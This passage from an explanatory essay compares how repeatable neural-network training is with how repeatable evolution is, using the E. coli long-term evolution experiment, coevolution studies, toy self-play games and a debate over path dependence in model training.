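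The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould took nearly the opposite view in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined replaying the tape of life from some early point, and doubted that anything like humans would appear again in a million replays. He called this sensitivity to past events **contingency**. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* opens with a passage in which he says that a major change at any step would have altered the final result. In effect, he denied that evolution is persistent.

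The philosopher John Beatty noticed that Gould described his thought experiment in two ways. In one, the replay starts from identical conditions and only later chance events differ, which is like changing only the order of a network's training data. In the other, the starting conditions differ slightly, which is like changing the network's initial weights.

One famous outcome of the LTEE fits Gould's view. The bacteria's broth contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so, and its numbers grew several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved it after more than 65,000 generations.

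The researchers had frozen samples of every population along the way, so they could replay the tape. They restarted this population from 16 points in its past, thousands of times in all. The ability evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, so an earlier mutation must have prepared the way. Blount and colleagues describe later work on how this happened:

- In the original ancestor, using citrate would have been slightly helpful. But mutants that could do so would have lost out to others with much larger gains on glucose.
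- After those glucose mutations had spread, using citrate became harmful.
- Further mutations made it slightly helpful again, at a time when no large gains were spreading. The citrate users survived long enough to improve.

This kind of history matters only when the effect of one mutation depends on others, a dependence biologists call **epistasis**. If every mutation had a fixed effect, the order in which mutations arose wouldn't change where selection led.

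The same holds for the two-weight network. With a loss of (*u* − 1)² + (*v* − 1)², the slope for each weight doesn't depend on the other weight, and every run ends at (1, 1). With the loss (*uv* − 1)², the slope for *u* is 2(*uv* − 1)*v*, which depends on *v*, and different runs end in different places. Interactions between weights don't always have this effect, but without them every run here would end in the same place.

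### Comparing like with like

Gould's outcome was a particular species. The loss is a very different kind of outcome, closer to fitness than to *Homo sapiens*. An argument that compares the losses of networks with the body plans of animals will find that training converges more, but partly because it uses a much broader outcome for training. Matching the levels gives a different picture:

| What one compares | Networks with different seeds | Bacterial lines from one ancestor |
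|---|---|---|
| The quantity that training or selection acts on | Nearly equal losses and test scores | Similar fitness on the food they evolved with |
| Behaviour in new conditions | From 0% to 66% right on sentences with subject and object swapped | At least six distinct types when tested on other foods |
| Internal parts | Most units in deeper layers have no close counterpart | Mutations often in the same genes, but rarely the same mutations |
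| Complete description | Different weights | A different set of mutations in each line |

The six types come from *Long-Term Experimental Evolution in Escherichia Coli. IV. Targets of Selection* (Travisano and Lenski, 1996). Travisano and Lenski tested one representative of each of the 12 glucose lines, after 2,000 generations, on 11 foods the lines had never encountered. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, in the same row of the table, varied in much the same way.

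The pattern also holds outside the LTEE. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species and found that replicate populations were usually similar in fitness, less similar in other traits, and least similar in their genes.

The argument's conclusion requires a difference between gradient descent and natural selection, and neither definition of "outcome" provides one. If the outcome is loss for networks and fitness for bacteria, premise 2 is true but premise 3 is mostly false. If the outcome is internal structure, premise 3 is mostly true, but the same claim is mostly true of gradient descent.

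A defender could rightly reply that laboratory bacteria aren't a fair sample of evolution, since most of life's history involved very different creatures in very different places. But the same correction applies to networks. Lineages in nature differ in body plan and environment, so the matching experiment would vary the networks' architecture, dataset and loss, which separate training runs usually share. Huh and colleagues' comparisons of vision models with language models come closest, and their highest neighbour overlap was only 0.16.

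Distant lineages can also converge on what they do but not on how they are built, as networks of different designs often do. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs in dead wood, dig through to them and pull them out. Woodpeckers do this with a beak and the aye-aye with its fingers, and neither has the other's tool.

Gradient descent and natural selection may still differ in degree. Gradient descent calculates how every weight should change at once, while natural selection can act on a useful mutation only after it appears. In the citrate case, 11 of the 12 populations missed a large gain that their species was capable of making. According to The LTEE, the experiment's website, the 12 fitness paths have been very similar but certainly not identical. Blount and colleagues say that lasting differences in fitness suggest the populations are climbing different fitness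 peaks.

Nobody seems to have measured gradient descent and natural selection on the same scale, for example with Lee and McShea's formulas. The closest comparison comes from Tkachenko and colleagues' simulated chemical classifier, where gradient descent repeated more of the classifier's structure across runs than evolution did, probably because the evolutionary version was noisier.

### When the target moves

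A fixed loss is a stable target. The PolyPythias models' training documents, for example, didn't change in response to the models. In nature, a lineage's surroundings often include other lineages that evolve in response to it, so a change in the lineage can change the target.

Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010), in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, tested this with a virus that infects bacteria. In some populations the bacteria evolved along with the virus, and in others they stayed the same. The viruses that coevolved with their hosts ended up far more genetically different from each other than those on the unchanging host. How much they had diverged was related to the range of hosts they could infect. So a moving target made replicate populations converge less, even from the same starting point.

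This also limits McShea's case. His theory requires a field that is stable for much longer than the guided thing takes to change, and he says ecological fields always are when selection is at work. That seems right for the rails but doubtful for a virus whose host changes as fast as it does. By McShea's own standard, the virus's evolution may be less goal-directed than the rails'.

Training can have moving targets too. In **self-play**, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, so whenever it improves, its opponent improves as well. A very small game shows what this can do to plasticity. Player one controls a number *x* and player two controls a number *y*. Player one uses gradient descent to make *xy* as small as possible, and player two uses it to make *xy* as large as possible. With very small steps,

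dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = x

so the point (*x*, *y*) moves in a circle around (0, 0) forever. The radius of the circle never changes, so it is a permanent record of the start, like *u*² − *v*² in the two-weight network. If something pushes the point onto a larger circle, it stays on the larger circle. The process is neither plastic nor persistent, although both players follow their slopes exactly. With steps of 0.1, things get worse. The point spirals outward, and after 100 steps it is about 1.64 times as far from the centre as it was at first.

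Gradient descent can still be plastic when the target moves. Suppose each player's loss also includes a small penalty for large numbers, 0.05*x*² for player one and 0.05*y*² for player two. The point now spirals in to (0, 0) from every start, halving its distance about every 140 steps. If player two's number is then frozen at 1, player one has a fixed loss and ends at −10 from every start. The same update rule can therefore be plastic with a fixed target, plastic with a moving one, or not plastic at all.

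Reinforcement learning on language models falls between the two cases. The scoring rule usually stays fixed, but the model learns from answers it writes itself. If the answers that happen to score well early are also long, training will favour length, and the next batch will contain more long answers. The runs from earlier sections whose results repeated to within about a point all started from the same trained model, so they provide little evidence about how far such effects could move models that started further apart.

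The fair contrast is between fixed and moving targets. Researchers have mostly measured how repeatable training is when the target is fixed, while biologists who doubt that evolution repeats itself mostly have moving targets in mind.

### Nudging a run onto another path

AI safety researchers have a closely related debate about how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training process. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger call this sensitivity **path dependence**, and say they are mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is. If path dependence is high, a model's early habits tend to persist, so researchers can learn something about the finished model by testing it partway through training, and early corrections can last. If it is low, two companies that follow roughly the same recipe should get similar models, but the final part of training may undo earlier corrections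 and make earlier test results out of date.

One reason given for expecting high path dependence resembles the citrate story. Some abilities need several parts that are useless on their own, so whether a network acquires such an ability may depend on what it happened to learn earlier in training.

In the comments on their post, one reader was willing to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training gives such repeatable results. Another disagreed, with a small experiment. It used a network 500 units wide on toy data, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that could be switched on and off:

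- Without the penalty, the network settled on one boundary between the two kinds of data points.
- With the penalty on throughout, it settled on a different one.
- With the penalty on for about 100 steps and then off, it kept a boundary unlike the first one for at least 5,000 more steps.

The second reader pointed out that agreement between seeds doesn't rule out high path dependence. Almost every random start could lead to the same ending, while a simple nudge still sends training somewhere else. Suppose only one random start in 10¹⁵ leads to some unusual ending. Researchers would almost certainly not see it even if they tried a million seeds. But that probability is about 2⁻⁵⁰, the chance of 50 coin tosses all coming up heads, and 100 training steps with a different loss may be enough to produce that ending.

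This reply concerns persistence. The penalty is a disturbance, and a process that was persistent with respect to the boundary would have returned to its usual one after the penalty was removed. The toy network didn't. A multi-seed study could have missed this and found the network perfectly plastic, because such a study varies the starting point without testing whether a disturbance changes the outcome.

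Smith and colleagues found that bacterial populations from the same founder usually ended up much alike, so chance mattered little. But the four strains kept different abilities to adapt, so history mattered a lot. Evolution, like training, can combine low variation between replicates with strong dependence on the starting point.

The first reader replied that the two of them agreed about the facts. In the first reader's view, someone could deliberately push a run to a different outcome, but the path hardly matters across the starting points that training actually uses, and they had used "path dependence" in that sense. The dispute is partly about the term and partly about which starting points and disturbances to count, and plasticity is undefined until someone specifies them. Another person in the thread, who broadly agreed with the second reader, suggested that path dependence is low for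 the loss but moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours, which fits the evidence from repeated training well.

### An objective that someone wrote down

One could also treat gradient descent as special because someone writes down the loss before training starts and the computer calculates its slopes at every step. In evolution, biologists calculate fitness only afterwards, as Smith and colleagues did from growth rates, and the bacteria would have evolved the same way without the calculation.

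This difference is real, but it is unrelated to convergence. In the two-weight network, the run from (1, −1) has an explicit objective and still ends at (0, 0), having learned nothing. The ball in the bowl reaches the same place from every start without a written objective. Someone who thinks an explicit loss makes gradient descent goal-directed therefore needs only one training run as an example. Neither agreement among a hundred seeds nor evidence that evolution converges just as well would change the strength of that argument.

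Using an explicit loss as the criterion also draws the line in a different place than the original argument did. Whitelam and colleagues' procedure uses only random mutation and selection, but it compares the loss before and after every mutation, so it has an explicit objective too. By this criterion, it belongs with gradient descent and not with the evolution of rails on Aldabra. The line would separate processes with a target someone specified from processes without one, and a breeder who selects only the heaviest bulls would be on the same side as someone training a neural network.
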